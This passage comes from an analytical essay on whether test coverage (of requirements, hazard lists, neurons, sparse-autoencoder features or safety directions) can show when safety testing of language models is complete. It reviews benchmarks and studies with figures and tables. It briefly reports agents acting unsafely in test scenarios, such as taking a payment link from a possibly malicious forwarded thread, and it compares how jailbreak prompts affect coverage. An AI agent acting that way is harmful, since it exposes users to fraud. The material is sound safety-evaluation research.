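where τ is zero or a negative number that the researchers tuned on a few examples. In the averaging function, the test with n = 7 and m = 5 is the only one that covers the requirement to return −1. Without that test, the method reports a gap.

To see whether such gaps are useful, Tambon and colleagues took faulty programs from two programming benchmarks, choosing faults that a random initial set of tests had missed. They then had a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, write additional tests, giving it either the faulty code with the unexercised lines marked or the prompt with the uncovered requirements marked.

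| New tests aimed at | HumanEval+: triggered, of 88 faults | HumanEval+: detected | LiveCodeBench: triggered, of 68 faults | LiveCodeBench: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexercised lines | 54 | 16 | 35 | 16 |
| Uncovered requirements | 81 | 43 | 52 | 39 |

A test triggers a fault if the faulty program behaves differently from a correct one. It detects the fault if its expected output is also right, so that the faulty program fails and the correct one passes. The difference between the number of faults triggered and the number detected matters for premise 3. Of the 54 HumanEval+ faults that the line-guided tests triggered, 38 went undetected because the tests' expected outputs were wrong. Avionics engineers avoid this problem by writing their tests from requirements. The problem also complicates the comparison, because showing the test writer the prompt instead of the faulty code may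 account for some of the advantage, regardless of the coverage measure.

The code was still a useful guide for testing, because line-guided tests found four faults on one benchmark and five on the other that the requirement-guided tests missed.

The method needs a prompt that states what the program should do, preferably in short, separate sentences. Tambon and colleagues found it harder to match tests to requirements in LiveCodeBench, where tasks are often presented within a story, and they expect that results may differ again for long industrial specifications. A language model sold as a general assistant has no such prompt. Its developer may have a usage policy, but a rule like "do not help with fraud" is much less specific than "return −1 if n is greater than m".

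### Counting hazards

Without full requirements, testers can start from a list of things that must not happen. The test cases in safety benchmarks for agents imply such a list. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to write this list out and look for gaps.

Their tool, SafeAudit, uses a language model to turn each benchmark case into a "MUST" or "MUST NOT" rule specific enough to prevent the unsafe behaviour in that case. An algorithm and a human reviewer reduce these rules to a compact set that still handles the whole benchmark. SafeAudit also works out sequences of actions that the agent's tools allow, such as searching for a contact and then sending a payment. It turns these into new scenarios with realistic requests from users who have no explicit malicious intent. The agent then attempts the scenarios while SafeAudit adds the benchmark's rules to its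 instructions one at a time. The uncovered rate is the share of all new scenarios in which a judge model still finds the agent's behaviour unsafe after the last rule is added.

Chen and colleagues took four environments from each of three benchmarks and ran 500 scenarios in each environment. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the uncovered rate was 52% to 70% for Agent-SafetyBench, 13% to 19% for AgentHarm and 42% to 78% for ToolSafety. In one of the new failures, which resembles the invoice example above, the agent replied to the correct email but took the payment link from a different, possibly malicious, forwarded thread.

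The headline result is that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered, though none of the AgentHarm results for the three main agents reached 20%. The uncovered share also varies widely by agent. In the same five Agent-SafetyBench environments, it was between 7% and 13% for GPT-5 and between 28% and 46% for Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rate to stronger safety training and a better ability to apply known rules to new cases. So the uncovered share depends on both the agent's skill at following rules and the benchmark's completeness.

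In a separate analysis, more than half of the remaining unsafe cases in most environments showed a pattern that the benchmark did not contain. The others were variants of known patterns that the rules had failed to prevent. The judge also adds some error, since it is right about 91.5% of the time. Replacing it with GPT-4.1 lowered the rate in one email environment from 56% to 46%. SafeAudit still found more than a simpler generator under both judges, so the blind spots seem real, although their size is uncertain.

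Chen and colleagues don't claim to have found all unsafe interactions. They consider the space of such interactions unbounded, so there is no complete list to use as the denominator for coverage.

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) gets a denominator for coverage by fixing the list of what to cover in advance. It describes each test prompt by a safety category, a writing style and a persuasion technique. The 14 categories, 6 styles and 5 techniques make 420 combinations, and a suite that includes them all has full coverage. Testers with less time can cover every pair of values instead, which takes only 84 prompts. This black-box method needs no access to the model's activations, and *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) describes its use on that model before release.

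In tests on nine models, ASTRAL found nearly twice as many unsafe behaviours as existing fixed datasets did with the same number of prompts. The coverage criterion can't account for all of this difference, because ASTRAL's prompt generator could also search the web for current topics and had examples that had already led to unsafe answers.

The main weakness is that Ugarte and colleagues took the list from earlier work, with the categories from one dataset and the styles and techniques from another. They mention language as a dimension that testers could add, since a model may be safe in one language and unsafe in another. Until somebody adds it, a suite written entirely in English can score 100%. A suite can also cover a category but miss important topics within it. In one existing safety dataset that includes drugs as a category, Ugarte and colleagues found that only one of 839 drug-related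 entries mentioned fentanyl, the leading cause of drug deaths.

Hazard coverage therefore misses any hazard that nobody listed, much as structural coverage misses any required behavior that nobody built. Avionics has this weakness too, but an aircraft system has a defined function, so analysts can work through the ways that function might fail. For a general-purpose model, they would first have to list the functions.

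### Unintended functions

The best argument for structural coverage is that it measures units that exist whether or not anyone thought of them, while a list of hazards is limited to what somebody thought of. In avionics, one official purpose of coverage analysis is to expose functions that no requirement mentions. In Tambon and colleagues' experiment, line-guided tests found a few faults that the other tests missed, which is modest evidence that looking at the implementation helps to find faults. On this view, a developer should cover the requirements and also measure structural coverage, as avionics developers do.

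Doing both takes more than measuring coverage, though. Avionics engineers also have to explain the unexercised code they find, and usually remove it if it isn't needed. If the developers of the invoice agent tried this with a dictionary of features, they might find that their requirements-based tests had left thousands of features unexercised, and pick one to explain.

Testers who find a feature that none of their tests activate would have to work out what it represents. This is usually done by reading inputs that activate the feature, so they would need to search a larger body of text for examples. Suppose they find that it responds to baroque music. No requirement for an invoice agent mentions baroque music, and most other features in the dictionary will also have no matching requirement, because the agent runs on a general-purpose model. In flight software, a branch that no requirement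 explains is unusual and worth investigating, but nearly all of a language model's features lack a matching requirement, so the lack of one no longer indicates a problem.

A shorter list of units, such as the safety directions in *RACC*, would make the work manageable. But those directions come from a set of harmful prompts, so they again depend on hazards that somebody has already thought of.

Removal is even harder because features share neurons, so suppressing one can disturb others. The agent's developers could rerun their tests afterwards, as avionics engineers do, but a side effect might appear in one of the model's many other abilities, for which they have no tests.

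They could instead leave the feature in place and have a monitor raise an alarm if it activates in use. NASA's handbook allows something similar for deactivated code. This seems feasible for one suspicious feature, but with thousands of unexplained features, most of them harmless, the alarms would go off constantly.

For neural networks, the FAA appears to define unintended behavior by the model's inputs instead of its implementation. In the list of properties that Bezzecchi and colleagues report, the term means the model's output for inputs outside its operational design domain. Engineers can guard against this in the cruise-level adviser by checking whether each input is in range, but a general-purpose language model has no agreed range to check against.

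Despite these difficulties, structural coverage has a more modest use. If the developers of the invoice agent found an unexercised feature for forged signatures, they might realise that their hazard list omits forged invoices, and add them. They could do this without tracing every feature to a requirement or removing any features. The finding would give them a reason to write more tests, but it would not show them when to stop testing.

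## What can be counted inside a language model, and what counting costs

Premise 1 requires a fixed total of units to divide by. For a language model, that total depends on whether developers count neurons, features or directions, and on some choices that have little to do with safety.

### Neurons and their ranges

Classic neuron coverage is the share of all neurons whose value has risen above a threshold t on at least one test. The model's architecture fixes the number of neurons, so anyone who has the model gets the same denominator. But coverage depends heavily on the rule for counting a neuron as covered. Wei and colleagues ran suites of harmful prompts on three models. With t at 0.25, the suites covered nearly every neuron. When a neuron had to rank among the ten most active to count, the same suites covered 5% or less.

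A single threshold also ignores how strongly a neuron responds. K-multisection neuron coverage, an older criterion for small networks, cuts each neuron's range of values into K sections and treats each section as a unit:

range coverage = sections that at least one test has reached ÷ (K × number of neurons)

To find the ranges, testers must first run the whole training set through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest values. Wei and colleagues consider this intractable for large language models. A smaller sample would be feasible, but the sections would then depend on the sample, and a test that pushed a neuron beyond its recorded range would cover none of that neuron's sections.

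Some coverage criteria have no natural maximum, so testers can't use them to work out how much is left to cover. One is NLC, which Ren and colleagues call the state of the art. It adds up how strongly the neurons in each layer vary together over the test suite, and one suite in Wei and colleagues' experiments scored about 4,944. Ren and colleagues also note that a related criterion, NLC+, is sensitive to the order in which the tests run, which makes its results somewhat random.

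### Features

A sparse autoencoder turns a vector of activations x into feature values z = σ(xE), where E is a matrix that the autoencoder has learned and σ sets most of the values to zero. Feature i counts as exercised if its value z_i exceeds a small threshold δ on at least one test:

feature coverage = features with z_i > δ on at least one test ÷ all features in the dictionary

Whoever trains the autoencoder sets the total number of features in advance by choosing the width of the dictionary. Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's small open Gemma 2 models, offers widths from about 16,000 to about 1 million features for the same model layer, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). The widths are powers of two, and nobody presents them as estimates of how many concepts the model has.

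*Less is Enough* uses a narrower total. A language model first judges which features matter for the task, and the total includes only those that fire at least once on a large reference corpus. This removes irrelevant and dead features, but it also removes features that the corpus doesn't activate, which could easily include one for a rare danger.

### Safety directions

Wei and colleagues extract their directions from the activations of 100 harmful prompts by principal component analysis. After they subtract the average activation vector μ, the first principal component, v_1, is the direction along which the remaining vectors vary most. The second, v_2, is the direction at right angles to v_1 that accounts for most of what is left, and so on. A new prompt x with activation vector h(x) then gets a score on each direction j:

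f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

direction coverage = directions with f_j(x) > ε on at least one test ÷ n

The tester chooses n. Wei and colleagues use 64 directions in each of four middle layers and average the results over the layers. The number of calibration prompts limits how many directions are available. Once their average is subtracted, 100 vectors span at most 99 dimensions, so 100 prompts can't yield more than 99 directions, however many kinds of harm the model could do.

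Here too, the level depends on the threshold ε. For one suite, raising ε from 3 to 8 lowered the level from 72% to 20%. Wei and colleagues chose a value of 5 by hand, which gave 52% for that suite. They also offer an automatic rule that sets ε at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, which gave 23%.

Testers can't simply use one threshold for all models, because activation sizes differ between models. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* reports that active features in a dictionary for Gemma 3 1B averaged about 280, roughly 160 times the values for two other small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M.

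### Do different dictionaries find the same features?

Features are the most attractive of these units because a person can often tell what they represent. If separate training runs consistently found the same features, developers could count those as the total and treat width as affecting only how finely features are divided.

The features in sparse autoencoder dictionaries mostly don't recur reliably enough across training runs to give a fixed set to count. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained dictionaries from five random seeds, so only the starting point and other random details of training differed. They compared 1,500 features for each pair of seeds. The share of features that two dictionaries had in common ranged from about 6% to 74%, depending on the setup.

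The amount of training data matters as well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens' worth of activations and compared each with a reference dictionary that had seen 500 million. For every feature, they looked for its best one-to-one counterpart in the reference, once by what activates the feature and once by what it contributes to the reconstruction. A strict match required both searches to pick the same counterpart and both similarities to exceed 0.7 on a scale where 1 is identical. For Gemma 2 2B, the results with two common types of autoencoder were:

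| Training tokens | Strictly matched features, BatchTopK | Strictly matched features, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The dictionaries look more alike under a looser standard. Even at 5 million tokens, the two searches agreed on a counterpart for 67% of the BatchTopK features. But counterparts can differ in meaning. In one ReLU pair of medium similarity, the small dictionary's feature responded to words about cancer and medical research, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

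With 25 million tokens, the small dictionaries nonetheless reconstructed the model's activations, which is their main purpose, almost as well as the reference did. Two dictionaries can therefore describe the same model about equally well while dividing it into largely different units.

Dictionaries have a reasonable defence against this evidence. Ghosh and colleagues summarise earlier work in which Lan and others found that the spaces spanned by the features are similar, even between different language models. Gerasimov and others found that the features that change with the seed carry little information for reconstruction or prediction, and that they lie in small subspaces that do recur. On this account, different training runs produce dictionaries that cover similar spaces but divide them into different features. That is reassuring for people who use dictionaries to study models, but it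 helps less with coverage, because a coverage tool counts the individual features.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that a correct number of features exists. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) considers concepts that span two or more dimensions rather than a single direction. An autoencoder that can use only a few entries at a time has to split such a concept among many entries.

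Suppose a model represents compass bearings as points on a circle of radius 1, and the autoencoder can use only one entry to represent any given bearing. An entry pointing θ degrees away from the true bearing leaves an error of at least sin θ. If the allowed error is 0.5, each entry covers bearings up to 30 degrees on either side, so six entries cover the circle. If the allowed error is 0.1, each entry covers less than 6 degrees on either side, and the circle needs 32. The same concept in the same model therefore adds either six or 32 units to the total, depending on the allowed error.

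### Choosing the best dictionary

A developer could choose the dictionary that scores best on standard benchmarks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested whether those benchmarks can identify the best one. He trained four similar variants of one type of dictionary, using three seeds for each, and scored ten snapshots of each run with the metrics in SAEBench, the usual evaluation suite.

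Only seven of the 34 metrics separated the variants clearly enough to rule out chance. On several of the others, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. Two kinds of metric measure how precisely people can remove a concept by switching features off. At some settings, scores on these metrics got worse as training went on, as if an untrained dictionary were better than a trained one. The benchmarks agreed moderately well when Chanin compared very different dictionaries, so they can rule out bad ones.

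Four of the seven usable metrics measure reconstruction. That doesn't help much here, because Ghosh and colleagues' dictionaries reconstructed activations about equally well even though their features differed.

### How many prompts it takes

A developer who accepts one dictionary anyway can use *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* to see how coverage grows as passages are added. The researchers drew random sets of short Wikipedia passages, in five increasing sizes, and counted the features that fired at least once. They repeated each draw five times for each of five combinations of model, layer and dictionary.

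Several dictionaries for the model's earliest layer needed about 2^14 prompts (16,384, although the paper gives it as roughly 8,000) to pass 99% coverage. Dictionaries of comparable size for deeper layers gained coverage more slowly.

The 99% is less impressive than it sounds. Activations in the earliest layer probably still reflect mostly the current word, so a varied vocabulary would account for much of the figure. The passages were also ordinary encyclopaedia text that nobody had chosen as a test, and nobody needed to check what the model would have answered.

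The authors drew a second curve that counts a feature only if at least 20 different prompts activate it. By this standard, a GPT-2 dictionary with 32,000 features and a Gemma dictionary with 65,000 differed substantially at the same number of prompts. When steering a model towards a topic, the authors ignore features activated by fewer than 20 prompts, because a few activations are too little evidence of what a feature means. Safety testers have the same lack of evidence but can't ignore rare features, because those may be the ones that matter.

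### Dead, rare and unreliable features

A dead feature never fires, so a test suite can't reach 100% while it remains in the total. Removing dead features seems sensible, but tests can only show that a feature didn't fire on a given amount of text. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied a model of gene expression, which works on genes instead of words. In dictionaries of 4,608 features per layer, the number that didn't fire on 100,000 held-out positions rose from 0 in the first layer to 70 in a late one. Some of those 70 might fire on the next 100,000 positions, so a developer who removes them from the total has to specify how much data was tested.

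In large dictionaries for language models, rare features are a bigger problem. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, kept a feature only if they could find 15 passages that activated it in 2 million tokens and it still fired when they shortened those passages. These two conditions excluded 51% of the features in Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 entries and 79% in those with a million.

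They then tested how reliably the remaining features fire. For each feature, they gave a language model the passages that had activated it, had the model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the feature. On average, 92% to 94% did in the dictionaries with 65,000 features, and 85% to 87% did in those with a million.

Most of the failures seem to come from the features themselves, not from new passages that imitated the originals poorly. Human judges, who did not know which passages had activated their feature, rated 79% of 62 passages that had failed to do so as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that had succeeded. Even among 1,347 features with clear meanings, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

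One known cause of false gaps in coverage is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. For example, a feature for mathematics may not activate on a text about algebra because the algebra feature activates instead. A test suite full of algebra problems could then leave "mathematics" on the list of gaps, and adding more algebra problems would not remove it.

A wider dictionary gives testers more specific units, but more of them are too rare to examine, and the rest respond less reliably.

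### What the dictionary leaves out

False gaps waste effort, but concepts missing from the dictionary are more dangerous because coverage shows no gap for them. The features in a dictionary don't add up exactly to the original activations, and coverage ignores the error. In the gene-expression model, the features accounted for about 85% of the variance in the best layers and 77% in the last layer, and no feature represented the rest.

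Researchers normally can't tell which concepts a dictionary has missed, because nobody has a list of the true ones. Chanin avoided this problem by training dictionaries with 4,096 entries on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Even if each entry perfectly captured a different feature, 12,288 features would have no entry of their own. A test suite could therefore activate every entry in the dictionary without showing whether it had activated the remaining features.

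Settings other than width also matter, including how many entries the autoencoder can use at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a synthetic experiment with 128 known features. One common type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 entries at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. The survey also warns against treating an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent, since the model may carry it in another combination of features.

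### One test suite, two dictionaries

In an invented example that combines these problems, an office assistant gets three test questions, about an invoice, a refund and a contract. Two researchers have each trained a dictionary on the same layer of the same model.

| Dictionary | Features | Features exercised | Coverage level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | money, law, medicine, code | money, law | 2 of 4, or 50% |
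| Fine | invoices, refunds, salaries, exchange rates, contracts, courts, medicine, code | invoices, refunds, contracts | 3 of 8, or 37.5% |

A rule to stop at 50% would end testing under the coarse dictionary but not under the fine one. A fourth test, about salaries, raises the level to 50% under the fine dictionary and doesn't change it under the coarse one. More detail can also raise the level. If a dictionary split only "money", into invoices and refunds, it would have five features, and the original three tests would exercise three of them, or 60%.

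*Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* reports GPT-2 coverage of 71.9% with a dictionary of about 32,000 features and 39.1% with one of about 128,000, using Wikipedia passages as the reference prompts. These percentages correspond to about 23,600 and 51,200 features, so the larger dictionary had more than twice as many exercised features despite its much lower score. The paper doesn't specify whether a feature had to fire once or on 20 prompts for this comparison. A developer who had promised 70% coverage could pass or fail depending on which of the two published dictionaries they chose.

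### Does the total have to be unique?

For some purposes, it doesn't matter much that another dictionary would give different numbers. Two teams that measure their suites with the same dictionary can still see which suite exercises more of it. *Less is Enough* found a correlation of 0.95 between the feature coverage of a training set and how well models performed after training on it, without showing that its dictionary was the only possible one.

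Even a comparison between two suites can depend on the dictionary. Suppose a second suite asks the office assistant about an invoice, a diagnosis and a programming bug. It scores 75% on the coarse dictionary, compared with 50% for the original suite, but both score 37.5% on the fine dictionary. Anyone claiming that one suite is broader should check that the ranking holds across a few dictionaries.

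Defenders of coverage could also point out that ordinary code has no unique total either, since coverage percentages differ between source and compiled code. Avionics developers still use coverage as a condition for stopping testing.

When a rule requires 100% coverage, with an explanation for each exception, the size of the total hardly matters because every item must be either covered or explained. Feature dictionaries contain features that never or rarely activate, which puts 100% out of reach and would leave a developer with thousands of exceptions to explain. The rule then has to set a lower percentage, and covering 70% of one dictionary may take far more testing than covering 70% of another.

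Developers could still agree to freeze one published dictionary, one threshold and one rule for dead features. Others could then reproduce the count, which would satisfy premise 1 as worded. But the total would be a convention, like the 64 safety directions. Somebody would still have to show that the chosen level means something for that dictionary, because its having worked for an earlier dictionary would not be evidence.

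### The cost of counting

Published dictionaries mostly cover small open models, not the largest ones. The following figures are for an imaginary model with 100 layers, each producing a vector of 10,000 numbers per token, at two bytes per number. It would have roughly 120 billion parameters. The test suite has 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in total.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
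|---|---|---|
| Activations for one token | 100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes | 2 megabytes |
| Activations for the whole suite | 2 megabytes × 100 million | 200 terabytes |
| One dictionary with a million features | 2 × 10,000 × 1 million | 20 billion parameters |
| Such dictionaries for every layer | 20 billion × 100 | 2 trillion parameters |
| One yes-or-no flag per feature | 100 million bits | 12.5 megabytes |

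The gene-expression study stored activations for about 4 million positions in 18 layers of 1,152 numbers each. At four bytes per number, the storage formula gives 336 gigabytes, which matches the size reported in the study.

Testers don't have to store 200 terabytes, because a program can check each activation as the model computes it, set a flag for each feature that fires, and discard the activation. If the program keeps each feature's highest value instead of a flag, at two bytes each, the record takes 200 megabytes and testers can change the threshold later. Switching to a new dictionary would require the discarded activations. The practical solution is to keep the text of the conversations, which takes well under a gigabyte, and run it through the model again whenever somebody proposes a different set of units.

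Measuring feature coverage would take about eight times as much computing as running the tests. To find out which features fire, a program has to multiply each layer's vector by that layer's dictionary, a 10,000-by-1-million matrix. Over 100 layers, this takes about a trillion multiplications per token, while the imaginary model needs about 120 billion.

The proportions are similar on a smaller scale. *HalluSAE* (2026), a method for detecting false statements, uses a dictionary of 131,072 features on each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. Multiplying out the sizes gives about 39 billion dictionary parameters, more than four times as many as the model has. The researchers used eight graphics processors and loaded the dictionaries layer by layer to save memory. In the steering experiments on small models, generating a token took more than 6 seconds with a dictionary attached, compared with 0.4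 seconds for a fine-tuned model without one. Those experiments ran research code on old hardware, and engineers could surely speed it up.

Training the dictionaries also takes data and computing power. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Gemma Scope's makers used 4 billion tokens for dictionaries of 16,000 features, 8 billion for those of 32,000 to 524,000, and 16 billion for those of a million. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes training transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, with a dataset of 10 billion tokens and 32 H200 processors. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they imitate what a part of the model computes.

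Ghosh and colleagues mainly find that training can often use much less compute, since a few million tokens are enough for good reconstruction. Coverage can't benefit much from this because it depends on getting the same features each time, and in their experiments that was the property that kept improving with more data.

### Access and updates

All of these measures require the model's internal activations. Outside evaluators who reach a model through a company's interface see only text, so they can't compute a coverage level or check one that the company reports. Ren and colleagues could study only open models for this reason, and Wei and colleagues list closed models as an open question for their method. The developer can compute coverage, but a safety case has to convince other people, and a regulator would need access to the model or a trusted auditor who has it.

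Developers also change their models often. Further training can invalidate a coverage result, just as rewriting the code can in avionics. Testers then have to at least rerun the suite and check that the dictionary still reconstructs the new activations well.

If the old dictionary still works after a model update, testers can keep it and the old total. But the model may have learned something during the update for which that dictionary has no feature. Training a new dictionary may add the feature, but it also replaces many of the others, so the new coverage percentage isn't comparable with the old one. Testers would have to justify the stopping level again each time they trained a new dictionary.

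### The cheap option

Safety directions avoid nearly all of this storage and computation. In the imaginary model, storing 64 directions in each of four layers takes 2.56 million numbers, compared with 2 trillion for the dictionaries, and recording the result takes 256 flags, one for each direction. Finding the directions takes one pass over 100 prompts, so a developer could repeat it after every update. Wei and colleagues found that the measure still mostly behaved as they wanted with only 20 calibration prompts, although 10 were too few.

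The drawback is that these directions describe little of the model. Llama 2 7B, one of the models that Wei and colleagues tested, has 32 layers, and each layer's vector has 4,096 dimensions. The method uses 64 dimensions in four of those layers.

The method finds its 64 directions using only harmful calibration prompts, after subtracting their average. This removes what the prompts have in common, so the directions describe how they differ, which is largely by topic. Wei and colleagues interpret five of the directions as deception, workplace harassment, sexual content, weapons and self-harm. A prompt can score highly by mentioning such topics without asking for anything harmful. In one of their examples, a question about how the model protects user data from hackers scored above a threshold of 2.5 on 24 of the 64 directions.

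Coverage depends on the choice of calibration prompts. Wei and colleagues found lower coverage for test suites on harm categories missing from the calibration set than for suites on categories it contained. They intended this, and it makes sense for checking a known list of harms. But if coverage were used as a stopping criterion, testers would gain little coverage by exploring a new kind of harm, such as an agent confusing two suppliers with similar names and paying the wrong one.

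## Whether higher coverage goes with finding more failures

Even if the total is only a convention, coverage could be useful provided that test suites with higher coverage reliably find more failures. Premises 2 and 3 imply that they will. If undiscovered failures use unexercised units, and exercising a unit exposes the failure, then a suite that exercises more units should find more failures. Researchers have tested this prediction on ordinary software for decades, and more recently on language models.

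### The baseline from ordinary software

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes studied five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. They made 31,000 test suites by drawing at random from the programs' existing tests, then measured each suite's statement coverage, decision coverage and modified condition coverage, a relative of MC/DC.

They then used mutation testing to measure how well each suite caught faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate error, and counts how many of these "mutants" the suite catches. In one mutant of the bill program, line 3 might read "share >= 100" instead of "share > 100". Tests with shares of 20 and 300 cover every line and make the decision come out both ways, but both would pass on the mutant because only a share of exactly 100 would expose the error.

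Inozemtseva and Holmes found a moderate to high correlation between coverage and fault detection across test suites of all sizes. But a suite with more tests usually runs more code and also catches more mutants, so size alone could make the two rise together. When they compared suites with the same number of tests, the correlation fell to low or moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage did. They concluded that coverage helps find under-tested code but should not be a quality target.

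Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes, replied in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that suite size is neither a confounding variable nor something experimenters should set directly. Testers who follow a coverage rule add tests until they satisfy it, so the size of the suite is a result of the rule. Holding size fixed also makes it harder to see a correlation between coverage and fault detection, because random suites of equal size tend to have similar coverage.

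The 2014 result applies to a team choosing between two suites of the same size, say 500 tests each, while the reply applies to a team deciding when to stop testing. For the second team, a coverage rule might work simply because it makes people write more tests. If so, a rule requiring the same number of tests would work as well, without the need to measure coverage. Any study of coverage in language models therefore needs a comparison with the same number of inputs of some other kind.

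### Erroneous inputs and harmless noise

Ren and colleagues included such a comparison in their experiments. Their main results cover BERT with 110 million parameters, T5 with 220 million and Llama-2 with 7 billion. They used seven coverage criteria, some at several settings, which gave 11 measures and 33 combinations of measure and model. The criteria include classic neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, and two that count neurons whose values leave their usual range.

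The main experiment used classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story. It started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. Altering these texts slightly produced two more sets of the same size. In the noise set, the model's answers stayed correct, while in the error set they became wrong. If coverage tracked failures, adding the error set should have raised it much more than adding the noise set.

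Text that the model got wrong raised coverage only slightly more than noise did. Ren and colleagues report a difference of 0.32 percentage points in their main finding and 0.28 elsewhere. Their published averages for each type of model work out to increases of about 4.8 points from errors and 4.6 from noise. Nearly all of the increase came from adding new text, whether or not the model got it wrong.

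Neuron boundary coverage counts neurons that go above or below a range recorded in advance. In the direct comparison for decoder-only models, noise raised it almost as much as errors did, by 21.6 points compared with 22.1. Without the noise set, some of the results would have looked impressive, such as the rise from 45.0% to 67.5% that one group of erroneous inputs produced on Llama-2, a decoder-only model.

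Chance does not explain all of the remaining difference, because in five repeated samples several criteria rose significantly more for errors than for noise. Neuron coverage at the highest threshold did so in all three types of model. But the difference is a fraction of a point, so testers could hardly use it to tell a suite full of failures from one full of harmless typos.

### The same suite at three thresholds

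The original 5,000 texts reached very different levels of classic neuron coverage depending on the threshold:

| Model | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 96.6% | 60.3% | 37.1% |
| BERT | 100.0% | 99.9% | 83.0% |
| T5 | 99.1% | 97.0% | 70.1% |

On Llama-2, a rule to stop at 95% would end testing only at the lowest threshold.

Ren and colleagues also built a deliberately narrow suite with as many texts as the original, all taken from a small subset and slight variants of it. At the lowest threshold, BERT reached 100.0% coverage on this suite too, so full coverage did not show that testing was broad. At the highest threshold, coverage was 65.7% for the narrow suite and 83.0% for the original. Higher thresholds are better for comparing suites because they leave room for a difference, but they don't establish what percentage is enough to stop testing.

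Coverage did much better as a measure of variety. The researchers added a third suite, with more variants of the same small subset, and checked whether the three suites' coverage followed the expected order. It did in 26 of 33 combinations for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation.

Coverage also reflected the balance of categories in 30 of 33 combinations. On Llama-2, coverage based on unusually strong activations was 29.1% for 2,500 texts from one category. It rose to 32.7% with 5,000 texts from that category and to 45.1% with 5,000 texts split between two categories, so the number of tests alone does not explain the increase.

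These experiments didn't count how many failures the varied and narrow suites found, so they don't show that the suites with higher coverage found more.

### Searching with coverage as a guide

A separate experiment did count failures. From 1,000 starting texts, the researchers generated 10,000 altered versions, either at random or by using coverage to choose which texts to alter further. The table shows how many of the altered versions a classifier got wrong.

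| Guide | Failures among 10,000 new texts |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three together | 2,045 |

Using all three criteria raised the failure rate by 4.56 percentage points, which is about 29% more failures. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, which doesn't match these results. Classic neuron coverage alone found only 15 more failures than random alteration, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

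This is the study's best evidence that coverage is connected with failures, because every method produced the same number of texts. Ren and colleagues think that a weak signal adds up when a search uses it repeatedly, since the search keeps returning to texts that produced something new inside the model. However, computing all three criteria took about 265 seconds in the classification experiment and more than two hours for translation and summarisation.

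The guided search found 456 more failures than the random one, but that difference doesn't show how many failures both searches missed, so it doesn't by itself justify stopping.

### Attack prompts and unusual prompts

Other researchers have reported a much larger effect for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, measured five criteria on four open models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 ordinary questions and added either 500 paraphrases of such questions or 500 attack prompts. These are the average relative increases in coverage, measured in the attention layers, the parts of a model that combine information from different tokens:

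| Criterion | Adding paraphrases | Adding attack prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 15.2% |
| Neurons that ranked among the ten most active | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| Distinct patterns of most active neurons | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| Clusters of activations | 24.1% | 45.9% |
| NLC, which measures how neurons vary together | 2.8% | 44.0% |

The criterion that counts distinct patterns is nearly useless here. In Llama-2's attention layers, 1,500 questions produced 1,500 patterns, so the criterion measured little more than the number of prompts.

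The other four criteria responded more to attacks than to paraphrases. Ren and colleagues found only a tiny difference, but this comparison was easier. A paraphrase closely resembles an ordinary question, while attack prompts often have unusual templates and instructions, and the study included no equally unusual harmless prompts. Attacks also raised coverage in the two models without safety training, including a 24% rise in neuron coverage in Pythia-12B. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual form of the prompts may be part of the reason.

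Another difference is that Zhou and colleagues used activations from the last token of the prompt, whereas Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens, which could have diluted a signal concentrated in one token. Neither team ran the other's comparison, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

One result from Llama-2 suggests that the rise in coverage was not specific to failures. Adding 500 harmful prompts of the kind that models normally refuse raised neuron coverage outside the attention layers by 2.85%, and adding 500 attack prompts raised it by 2.84%.

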